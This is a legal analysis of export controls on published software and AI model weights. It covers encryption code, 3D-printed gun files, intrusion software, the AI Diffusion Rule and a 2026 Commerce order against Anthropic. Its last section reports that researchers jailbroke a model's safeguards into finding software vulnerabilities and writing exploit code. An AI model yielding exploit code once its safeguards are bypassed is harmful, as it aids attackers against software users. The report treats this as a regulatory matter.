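The American definition closely follows that of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 participating states, according to its statement on its 2025 meeting. The arrangement's General Technology Note, which Global Affairs Canada reproduces in the Canadian control list, exempts technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research and the minimum information necessary for a patent application. Its General Software Note exempts public-domain software. The arrangement does not bind exporters directly, so each state has to put these notes into its own law.

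The EU has copied these general notes into Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, its list of dual-use items. In EU Monitor's text, the software note exempts software generally available to the public, software in the public domain, and the minimum object code needed to install, run or repair an item whose export the authorities have already approved. Commercial programs sold openly at retail can count as generally available even if they are not free to copy. The software note applies only to Categories 1 to 9 of the list, so it leaves out nuclear software, which is in Category 0. The European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) gives nuclear technology its own public-domain exemption. The November 2025 update did not change any of the general notes, according to the European Union's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

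The EU and US rules differ most plainly on encryption. In the EU, information-security software can't use some of the software note's exemptions, but it can use the one for software in the public domain. If a Berlin developer posts encryption code for anyone to copy, the code is therefore outside the control list, and the developer doesn't have to notify anybody. In the United States, published encryption software falls outside the EAR only if it meets further conditions.

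Putting software online can be an export under EU law, because the regulation's definition includes making software available in electronic form to people outside the EU's customs territory, according to EU Monitor's copy of the text. The Berlin developer therefore exports a program by posting it where somebody in Brazil can download it. This export normally needs no licence because the note removes the program from the list.

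In the United Kingdom, the law depends on where the exporter is. Regulation 2021/821 applies in Northern Ireland, according to the UK government's *UK export control list 2025* (2025). Great Britain uses an "assimilated" regulation, inherited from the EU and since amended. The UK government's *NTE 2025/13 The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) describes updates that keep the UK list in line with Wassenaar's. The British government defines the public domain much as BIS defines "published". The software must be available without restrictions on further dissemination, apart from normal copyright. The UK has no equivalent of the deemed export, so a developer in London can show unpublished source code to a foreign colleague there without exporting it, provided nothing leaves the country.

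British researchers have less freedom than American ones to share work before publication. Under the EAR, a scientist can send a paper to a foreign editor for review because she intends to publish it. WorldECR (2024), a trade journal on export controls, reported that British officials clarified in August 2024 that controlled research sent abroad for peer review needs a licence because it is not yet public. The requirement no longer applies once the research is published. The University of Cambridge's *Publications and export controls* distinguishes publishing from sharing controlled work before publication. On this reasoning, a British developer can post model weights directly to a public website, but may need a licence to send controlled weights to a foreign partner for testing first.

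Gated releases may also fare worse in Britain. The University of Cambridge's *Exemptions* advises that information is not in the public domain if it requires registration, has access restrictions or comes only from a supplier who controls the supply. On that view, even a free model might not qualify if users had to create an account, although a similar arrangement would probably qualify in the United States. This is one university's advice to its staff, not a court's reading of the law, but a developer planning a single worldwide release would do well to meet the stricter standard.

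### End-use controls on public software

Lawyers call end-use controls "catch-all" controls when they cover items not on any control list. The EAR's end-use controls apply only to items subject to the EAR, so they do not cover published software.

The position is less clear in the EU. Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821 requires a licence for an unlisted dual-use item if the authorities inform the exporter that it may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. An exporter who already knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The software note exempts public-domain software only from the categories on the list. Such software is therefore unlisted, so Article 4 can still apply to it. The nuclear technology note has broader wording, under which "controls on 'technology' transfer" do not apply to public-domain information, and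 an exporter could argue that this rules out Article 4 as well. But that note is in the same annex as the list, so a licensing authority could answer that it concerns only listed technology. For software, the wording better supports the authority's position that Article 4 applies.

British advice conflicts on whether the public-domain exemption applies to controls on weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The UK government's *End-use controls applying to WMD-related items, including technical help* lists public-domain software and technology among the things these controls do not cover. Cambridge tells its researchers that the exemptions do not apply to WMD controls. The University of Warwick's *Activities Subject to Export Control* says that WMD controls take priority over the public-domain exemption, and Imperial College London says that military and human rights concerns do too.

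The universities may be applying to public-domain software a caveat that the government attaches to basic scientific research, which is still subject to end-use controls. On weapons of mass destruction, the government's specific statement about public-domain software deserves more weight, because the government runs the licensing system. That statement doesn't settle the question for military end uses, so Imperial's caution there is reasonable.

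End-use controls are hard to apply to a public release because they depend on what the exporter knows or suspects about how someone will use the item. A developer who posts a chemistry model publicly may accept that some bad actor could download it without having any particular one in mind. If a missile laboratory asks for help running the model, however, the developer knows of a particular user. Sending the laboratory another copy of a public file would add little, but British controls also cover technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction. The developer could therefore need a licence to help the laboratory even if the model itself needed none.

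## When have governments kept control over published code?

American regulators have kept some published code under export control in two fields, encryption and gun-making. Both exceptions are in section 734.7 of the EAR, which defines "published". Regulators created them by rule, without a new Act of Congress. The encryption controls once required a licence to post source code online. Two appeals courts questioned those controls on free-speech grounds in 1999 and 2000, but no appellate decision striking them down is still in force.

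### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its rules for arms exports. American intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign messages, and officials feared that strong encryption would make those messages unreadable. The controls applied even to published software. Philip Zimmermann faced a criminal investigation for publishing PGP, the email-encryption program he wrote, on the internet.

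The best-known challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, who had devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), he wanted to publish a paper setting out the mathematics, two C programs, and English instructions that restated the programs in prose. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and conceded only after he sued that the paper was exempt. In 1996 a federal district court in California ruled that his source code was speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

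President Clinton then moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which ordinarily exempted published software. But *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), kept encryption software subject to the EAR "even when publicly available" and required a licence to send it anywhere except Canada. A printed book of encryption source code was exempt, but the same code on a floppy disk was not, and the bureau reserved the option to control printed code that a scanner could read. The agency said the government controlled encryption software for what it did on a computer, not for any ideas it conveyed, a reason the current regulation still gives.

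### Bernstein and Junger

Bernstein extended his case to the new rules and won again in the district court. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, agreed with him by two votes to one. The majority held that encryption source code was expressive, because cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely and to check one another's work. It also objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, that cases referred to the President had no deadline, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

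The ruling was fairly narrow, covering source code as cryptographers use it and taking no position on object code. It lasted less than five months. In September, the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its controls before the rehearing, which became moot, and in 2003 the district court dismissed the rest of the case because Bernstein faced no concrete threat of enforcement. MTSU's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*, an encyclopedia entry on the 1997 district court decision, calls that decision the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment. Lawyers can cite it, but a district court's decision does not bind other judges.

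Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were on the control list. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but he would need one for the electronic version if it contained listed code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores that most people cannot read.

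The Sixth Circuit left open whether the controls were lawful and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the newly relaxed rules. It said judges should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Under the test it chose, intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them directly. The judges accepted that national security could outweigh free speech. *Junger* binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee on whether source code is protected, but the court did not find that any export control failed the test.

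### From a licence to an email

In January 2000, new rules overtook both cases. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let developers post open-source encryption code without a licence or prior review, as long as they sent the agency the web address or a copy by the time they posted it. Developers had worried about who might download their code, but under the rule, posting it for everyone did not by itself amount to knowledge of a prohibited export, and they did not have to screen visitors. In October, a further rule in the Federal Register (2000), the government's official journal, extended this permission to object code compiled from such source code, provided the object code was free.

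At first, posted source code was still subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and developers relied on a licence exception. In September 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rules so that posted code fell outside the EAR once its developer had sent a notification email. Most developers no longer need to send one. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021), which took effect in March 2021, dropped the notification for public source code unless it uses "non-standard cryptography". BIS estimated that this would reduce notifications about public encryption software by 80 per cent.

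Non-standard cryptography means cryptography with proprietary or unpublished functions, including algorithms neither approved by a recognised standards body nor otherwise published. Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* points out that open-source projects rarely contain any, because an algorithm stops being unpublished once its code is public. However, BIS evidently expected about a fifth of the notifications to continue, and the remaining notification requirement would apply to almost nothing if posting code always made its algorithm standard. A developer who posts a home-made cipher should probably send the notification email, since it takes little effort.

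The notification goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and to a coordinator at the National Security Agency. Under BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items*, a developer who gave a web address must notify them again if the address changes, but not each time the code there changes. A developer who sent a copy of the code instead must send a new copy whenever the cryptographic functions change.

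Section 734.7(b) also keeps some free programs under control if their source code is private:

| What the developer posts for anyone to download | Status under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Source code that uses standard cryptography | Outside the EAR, with no notification |
| Source code that uses non-standard cryptography | Outside the EAR once the developer has notified the government |
| A compiled program whose source code meets either description | Outside the EAR |
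| A compiled program listed under 5D002, with private source code | Still subject to the EAR |
| A compiled mass-market app, with private source code | Outside the EAR once the developer has classified it and made any required report |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page, *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, still describes the notification email as a condition for all public encryption source code. The binding regulation requires it for only some of that code. The guidance page also says that a product does not become public merely because it includes open-source encryption. A company that builds a private messaging app around a public encryption library has made a new item and must classify the whole app.

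### Files that make guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, distributes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. The State Department regarded such files as technical data on its munitions list. According to Everytown (2020), a group that campaigns for gun control, the State Department acted against the company as soon as the files appeared online and then blocked anyone from publishing them. CSIS's *Fired Up Over Firearms* explains the legal theory that publishing information on a web page may be enough to export it, since people everywhere can open the page at once.

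The company sued on free-speech grounds. Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records that a federal appeals court refused in 2016 to suspend the controls while the case continued, without deciding whether the files were speech, and that the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but a group of states sued and blocked it.

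In January 2020 the Trump administration moved many firearms, and related software and technology, from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Under Commerce's ordinary rule, a gun file would have become exempt as soon as somebody posted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) therefore added section 734.7(c) to prevent this. A district court temporarily kept the files under State's control, but the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the transfer. That ruling took effect on 26 May 2021, according to a Federal Register notice (2021).

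The text in eCFR keeps a published file subject to the EAR if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), under one of four ECCNs.
2. Somebody has made it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format, such as AMF, which describes objects for 3D printers, or G-code, which directs the movements of machine tools.
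3. It is ready for insertion into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or other equipment that uses it to make the frame, the receiver or the complete firearm.

A G-code file for milling a rifle receiver meets all three conditions. A history of the rifle, photographs of it and written assembly instructions do not. A file for printing an ammunition magazine also seems to fall outside the paragraph, because a magazine is not a frame, a receiver or a complete firearm.

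It is less clear whether the rule covers computer-aided design (CAD) files, which describe an object's shape and normally have to be run through another program before a printer can make the object. BIS guidance says that the type of file doesn't matter if a program can process it into code capable of making a listed firearm, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). This is broader than a literal reading of "ready for insertion", which might exclude CAD files. The guidance's reach depends largely on how much processing BIS has in mind, since a skilled user could eventually turn almost any accurate drawing into a printable file.

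The paragraph may also leave a gap for email. Everytown's *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation* describes several states' objection that a supplier could advertise gun files online and then email them to whoever asked. If anyone could get the files that way, the supplier could argue that they were published but not posted on the internet, so the exception did not cover them.

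Anyone who wants to post a covered file needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The agency treats the posting as a release to every country, and no licence exception is available. Defense Distributed still distributes its files through its website, but it now screens visitors, encrypts the transfers and excludes people outside the United States. BIS tightened its other firearms rules in 2024 and then reversed course in *Revision of Firearms License Requirements*, which left section 734.7(c) unchanged.

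### Intrusion software

Governments have also put hacking tools on control lists without exempting published ones. In December 2013 the Wassenaar states agreed to control the systems and software used to create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. They defined intrusion software as software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections, and that either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The main targets were companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

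The EU put the entries on its own list at the end of 2014. In May 2015 BIS proposed an American version that would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. BIS also planned to refuse most applications for products that included or supported "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

Security researchers objected that defenders use the same techniques as attackers. A researcher often writes code that exploits a flaw to prove that the flaw is real. An explanation of that code sent to a software company abroad could have counted as controlled technology, and so could a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office, because of the deemed export rule. Google said it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences, and argued that nobody should need one to report a bug.

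BIS noted that published information would remain exempt. The exemption did little for private bug reports, and a licensing delay would have come when the reported flaw was most dangerous.

BIS did not adopt the proposal, and the United States renegotiated the controls with the other Wassenaar states. In December 2017 they agreed that the technology controls would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or responses to cyber incidents, and they narrowed the software entry to tools that command and control intrusion software. BIS implemented the revised controls in March 2022, with a licence exception that covers most exports. The exception is limited for government customers in some countries, and it does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

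Section 734.7 has no paragraph on intrusion tools, so the ordinary publication rule applies to them. The public version of the Metasploit Framework, an open-source program for testing whether a network can withstand attack, is outside the EAR if any encryption in it meets the conditions for public encryption code. A company that sells a similar private tool to one foreign customer has to check the control list. The difference makes some sense, because defenders depend on public tools, while the spyware companies that worried governments in 2013 kept their products secret.

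### Is code speech?

BIS can add another exception to the publication rule fairly easily because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the usual duty to propose a rule and invite comments, as the agency noted in its 2021 encryption rule. The Act also rules out most ordinary court review of the agency's decisions, so a constitutional claim is one of the few ways to challenge a new exception. The outcome of such a claim would depend partly on whether the code counts as speech.

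Courts agree that code can be speech but differ on how much its function matters. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that programmers can communicate with one another through source code and even object code. But it upheld a ban on distributing the program because the ban was aimed at the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a disc, which it did not consider speech. A court may therefore find that code is speech and still uphold a ban on distributing it.

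The most important recent ruling is the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided on 12 February 2026. It concerned a 2018 New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers digital models that can program a 3D printer to make guns or gun parts, including magazines. The three judges unanimously held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. They said anyone who claims its protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates something, and that courts should consider the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose.

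The Third Circuit rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to music, because playing a score is always expressive while running a program may not be. It found code closer to navigational charts, which convey information but have been treated by courts as technical products. The court did not decide whether gun files are speech, because the company's complaint had not explained what its various files contained or how people used them, and the company had turned down a chance to amend it.

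Because the case was about a state law, it does not affect section 734.7(c). Its reasoning would still help BIS defend that section, which covers files that are ready to run a machine but not written explanations. The 1996 encryption rule was much more vulnerable to challenge because it required researchers to get a licence before posting code they had written for one another to read. But section 734.7(c) also makes people get permission before they publish, which is what troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. If a court found some gun files expressive, it would have to consider whether BIS's licensing process has adequate limits and deadlines. The current encryption rule is easier to defend because developers only have to send an email, so officials have no application to refuse.

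*Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) says the decision improves technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, at least for code that judges find expressive. That is true where the question was open, but in the Sixth Circuit *Junger* already protects source code without requiring evidence of how anyone uses it. The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to resolve what it describes as a split between the appeals courts. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the justices requested an answer, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will take the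 case.

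## How did the United States control model weights while exempting open ones?

American regulators kept control over encryption code and gun files even after publication, but when they wrote a new control on AI model weights in January 2025, they exempted published weights. The control was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted exports of advanced chips. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes the rule's controls on model weights as the first ever. The bureau never enforced them and repealed them in November 2026, but they show how a government might define which models are too advanced to export freely, and how much that definition can depend on which weights other developers publish.

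### Which models did the entry cover?

The rule created ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. An operation, often called a FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. BIS controlled the weights and not the rest of the model because developers often publish the architecture and supporting code, or rivals can reverse-engineer them.

BIS used the amount of computation as a stand-in for what a model can do. For a given architecture, more computation tends to produce a better model, and developers fix a "compute budget" before they start training, so a company could tell in advance whether its model would reach the threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because companies around the world already held the weights of smaller models, including some made by foreign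 developers, and because officials expected the next generation to be considerably more dangerous. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS did not think any existing model met the entry's criteria, but it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

A technical note explained how to count training operations. In a simple network with N weights, passing one item of training data forward takes about 2N operations, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about 4N. Training on D items therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. For a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with a trillion weights, all active for every token, would reach 10^26 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens. The total included fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, but not collecting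 and cleaning the data.

A developer might have tried to stay below the threshold by having a large closed model write the training data for a smaller one. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in its counting rules. If more than a tenth of the smaller model's training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the smaller model's total. If the weights of the model that wrote the data were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training that model too.

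Suppose a company used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a small model, a fifth of them on private data generated by a closed model that had taken 8 × 10^25 operations to train. The closed model's training would be added to the count, bringing it to at least 1.1 × 10^26, so the small model would be covered. If an open model had generated the same data, its training would not have counted, and the small model would almost certainly have stayed below the threshold.

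### Who could receive the weights?

Exporters needed a licence to send model weights to any country, including Canada. BIS would presumptively refuse applications for recipients headquartered outside a favoured group: the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members. A company headquartered in the group could receive weights under a licence exception if it stored them in a facility that met set security standards. The facility could be anywhere except Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

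Where a recipient was headquartered therefore mattered more than where it operated. A German company could have kept controlled weights in its data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company's office in Berlin would have needed a licence that BIS was likely to refuse. The favoured group also had the easiest access to chips. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* criticised the rule for leaving out friendly countries, including Iceland, Israel and much of the EU.

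Companies headquartered in the group did not need a licence to let their permanent employees see the weights as part of their jobs. An American laboratory could have let its Indian engineers work with them. By contrast, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026 at first covered even the company's own foreign staff.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put no new limits on using a model through an app or an API. It wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting people abroad keep using the models. A customer in São Paulo could therefore have sent questions to a controlled model but not obtained a copy.

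When a cloud company trains a model for a customer, the customer receives the weights and may send them abroad. BIS therefore told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer training a model of this size had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the favoured group, and to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. *Throwing Away The Toaster* argues that this in effect restricted renting computing power to Chinese AI developers, and that the gap reopened when BIS abandoned the rule. BIS's November 2026 control on data centres now deals with rented computing directly.

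### Models trained outside the United States

A foreign developer could have needed an American licence too. Under a new foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l), weights described in 4E091 were subject to the EAR if the developer trained them abroad on advanced chips or servers that were also subject to the EAR. BIS treated the chips as "major components" of the plant that produced the weights. It reasoned that nobody could train at this scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made directly with American technology.

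Suppose a French company trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on American-designed chips in Norway and wanted to send the weights to a customer in India. It would have needed a licence from BIS, even though the model had never been in the United States and no American was involved in the sale. Fine-tuning the model on other hardware would not have removed the requirement. But if the company had posted the weights on a public website, it would not have needed a licence.

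### Three exclusions

The Bureau of Industry and Security left out three groups of models that met or exceeded 10^26 operations:

1. models whose weights were published;
2. closed models built on published ones with a limited amount of further training;
3. closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model.

The exclusion for published weights had no upper limit on training compute, so an open model trained with 10^27 operations would have been exempt. The exclusion BIS wrote was largely redundant, since published material is already outside the EAR.

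The allowance for further training was more useful to companies that adapt open models and keep the results private. They could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent, whichever was higher. Those figures come from the entry itself, but BIS's introduction to the rule gives 2 × 10^25, and the Mondaq article on the rule gives 10^25 or 10 per cent.

It is also not quite clear what the 25 per cent was a share of. The entry refers to the training operations "defined in Note 2", but it has two notes with that number. One defines an operation, which suggests a quarter of the model's entire training. The other concerns the number of operations needed to match the best published model. BIS may have meant the second, because under the first reading the fixed allowance would never have helped anyone, since a quarter of any total above 10^26 is more than 2.5 × 10^25.

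Each example below has the same result under either reading. Each row is a separate case and assumes that nobody has published a more efficient way to match the best open model.

| Model | Total operations | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | 3 × 10^26 | No, because its weights are published |
| Closed model that adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 | No, because the addition is below 2.5 × 10^25 |
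| Closed model that adds 4 × 10^25 to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26, the best available | 2.4 × 10^26 | No, because the addition is below 25 per cent |
| Closed model that adds 10^26 to the same open model | 3 × 10^26 | Yes, because the addition exceeds both limits |
| Closed model trained from scratch, when matching the best open model takes 2 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | No, because it used fewer operations than that |
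| The same closed model, when matching the best open model takes 8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |

A closed model that qualified for an exclusion was still subject to the EAR because its weights were unpublished. Its developer therefore had to check the recipient and the intended use.

### How an open release could raise the threshold

The last two rows of the table describe the same closed model. Its legal position differs only because, in one case, somebody has published a larger open model. In effect, 10^26 was a minimum threshold that could rise whenever a developer released a large enough open model.

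Suppose an American company has two closed models, one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the other with 5 × 10^26, and no open model comes close to either. 4E091 covers both. Another developer then publishes a model so capable that matching it would take 3 × 10^26 operations, even with the most efficient published methods. The threshold for closed models rises to 3 × 10^26, so the company may now export its smaller model without a licence under 4E091, while its larger model remains covered. The effect would be the same whether the new open model came from California or China, because the definition of "published" does not depend on who publishes.

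The threshold could rise, but BIS specified that it should not fall as methods improved. If researchers later found a way to match the open model with 10^26 operations, the threshold would have stayed at 3 × 10^26. To find the current threshold, a company could rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, if they had issued any. It could also ask BIS to classify its model.

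BIS reasoned that a weapons programme would not bother to steal a closed model if it could download a better one. That is sensible, but its test did not quite match this reasoning. BIS's introduction describes the exempt models as "less powerful" than the best open one, whereas the control entry compared only the number of training operations. A closed model that outperformed every open model could therefore have been exempt if its developer had secret methods that needed less computation.

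Open models could also have improved without raising the threshold. Suppose an open developer published an excellent model and an efficient training method that let anyone match it with 5 × 10^25 operations. The threshold would have stayed at 10^26, so a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a licence even if it was worse than the one everybody could download. The threshold rose when open models took more computation to match, whether or not they were better.

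This would have mattered by 2026, when the best open models were not far behind the closed ones. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June, and that US government evaluators judged it comparable overall to a US model about six months older. If BIS had been enforcing the rule, such releases might have freed all but the newest American models from control. That would have depended on how much computation it took to match the American models, which efficient Chinese training methods could have kept low.

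### Why did BIS exempt open weights?

When the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks, it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a control at that level would not have covered any known open model. It also judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power and partly because developers of closed models had better methods that they had not published.

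BIS's other reasons for exempting open weights concerned who uses them. Small research groups use them to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies use them to build products that need expertise the big developers lack (BIS's example was translation apps). Governments and independent researchers can also examine an open model for dangers. Only the developer, those who negotiate access, and thieves can use a closed model's weights, so a leak may help criminals and hostile governments a great deal while helping honest users little. This is probably BIS's best argument for treating the two kinds of model differently, and it doesn't depend on open models being weaker.

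BIS's assessment that open models were weaker now provides much less reason to exempt their weights. Open models still lag closed ones by about six months, but models are far more capable than they were in January 2025. BIS said the government would keep monitoring open models and consider what to do if the risks grew, as a 2024 report by another Commerce Department agency had recommended.

Critics mainly objected that the rule was too strict. Several prominent American technology companies said it would hamper their business without addressing the security problem, although other AI companies supported it, according to *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* summarises the critics' fear that foreign competitors would fill the gap and catch up. These complaints concerned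 the whole rule, and applied at least as much to its limits on chips as to its control on weights.

The exemption is the rule's weak point for anyone worried about dangerous models spreading, because a company that could not get a licence to send weights to one university in India could still have posted them online for anyone to download. A company that has spent heavily on training a model has a commercial reason not to give it away. But the law does not require it to keep the weights private, and the commercial reason does not apply to a developer whose strategy is to release its best models openly.

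### Non-enforcement and repeal

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS objected that the rule burdened industry, stifled innovation and offended countries it had put in a "second tier" (Swanson 2025, *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule*). None of these objections was specific to model weights, so the announcement doesn't show that BIS had come to think weights should be free of control.

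The entry stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for the next 18 months. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* said it had "effectively been removed", but BIS could have withdrawn its promise not to enforce the entry more easily than it could have written a new rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed 4E091, its foreign direct product rule and the licence exception for favoured destinations, according to Holland & Knight. The firm describes new controls on chips, data centres and chip manufacturing, but lists no replacement for the control on weights. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), likewise presents the new rule as a measure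 about remote access to chips and servers. ("Super intelligence" is the term the government now uses for artificial intelligence, under an executive order.) The new rule is an interim one, and BIS is accepting comments on it for 60 days, so it could still change.

Closed weights therefore no longer have their own entry on the control list, and they are EAR99 unless another entry covers them. BIS can still require a licence by letter, as it did with Anthropic. Developers of open models were in the same position before, during and after the rule, because their exemption comes from section 734.7, not from the notes to 4E091.

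## Can export law restrict access to a model that never leaves its servers?

People who use a closed model through an app or an API never receive its weights, so 4E091 would not have covered this use even if it had been enforced. For years BIS treated remote use as a service outside the EAR. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position in a letter to Anthropic. It withdrew the letter's requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on its legality.

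### BIS's opinions on cloud computing

In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) said that providing computing power over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. It would, however, be exporting if it sent them unpublished software or manuals to help them use the service. It might also need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, because the limits on US persons' support for weapons programmes also cover services.

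In 2011 BIS concluded that a cloud company does not need a deemed-export licence for foreign administrators who maintain its systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013). That opinion concerned customers' content on the servers. Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* points out that giving the same administrators access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence. An AI laboratory could therefore need a licence to let a foreign engineer open its model weights.

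The closest precedent for an AI model is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), about online stores whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, even when foreign governments used sensitive encryption programs this way, because users only send in data and get processed data back. But it added that there "may be export of technology in this context" and did not explain further. This caveat matters more for AI than it did for most software in 2014, because a language model can give customers instructions they did not have, rather than just process their own figures as a payroll program does.

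These opinions are not binding law. Each depends on the facts in the request, and BIS can change its position. Still, companies have widely relied on them, and BIS had all three on its website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

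The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the letter to threaten criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

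The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the jailbreak gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed nothing unique to Mythos. Every less capable model the company tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern to weigh against it.

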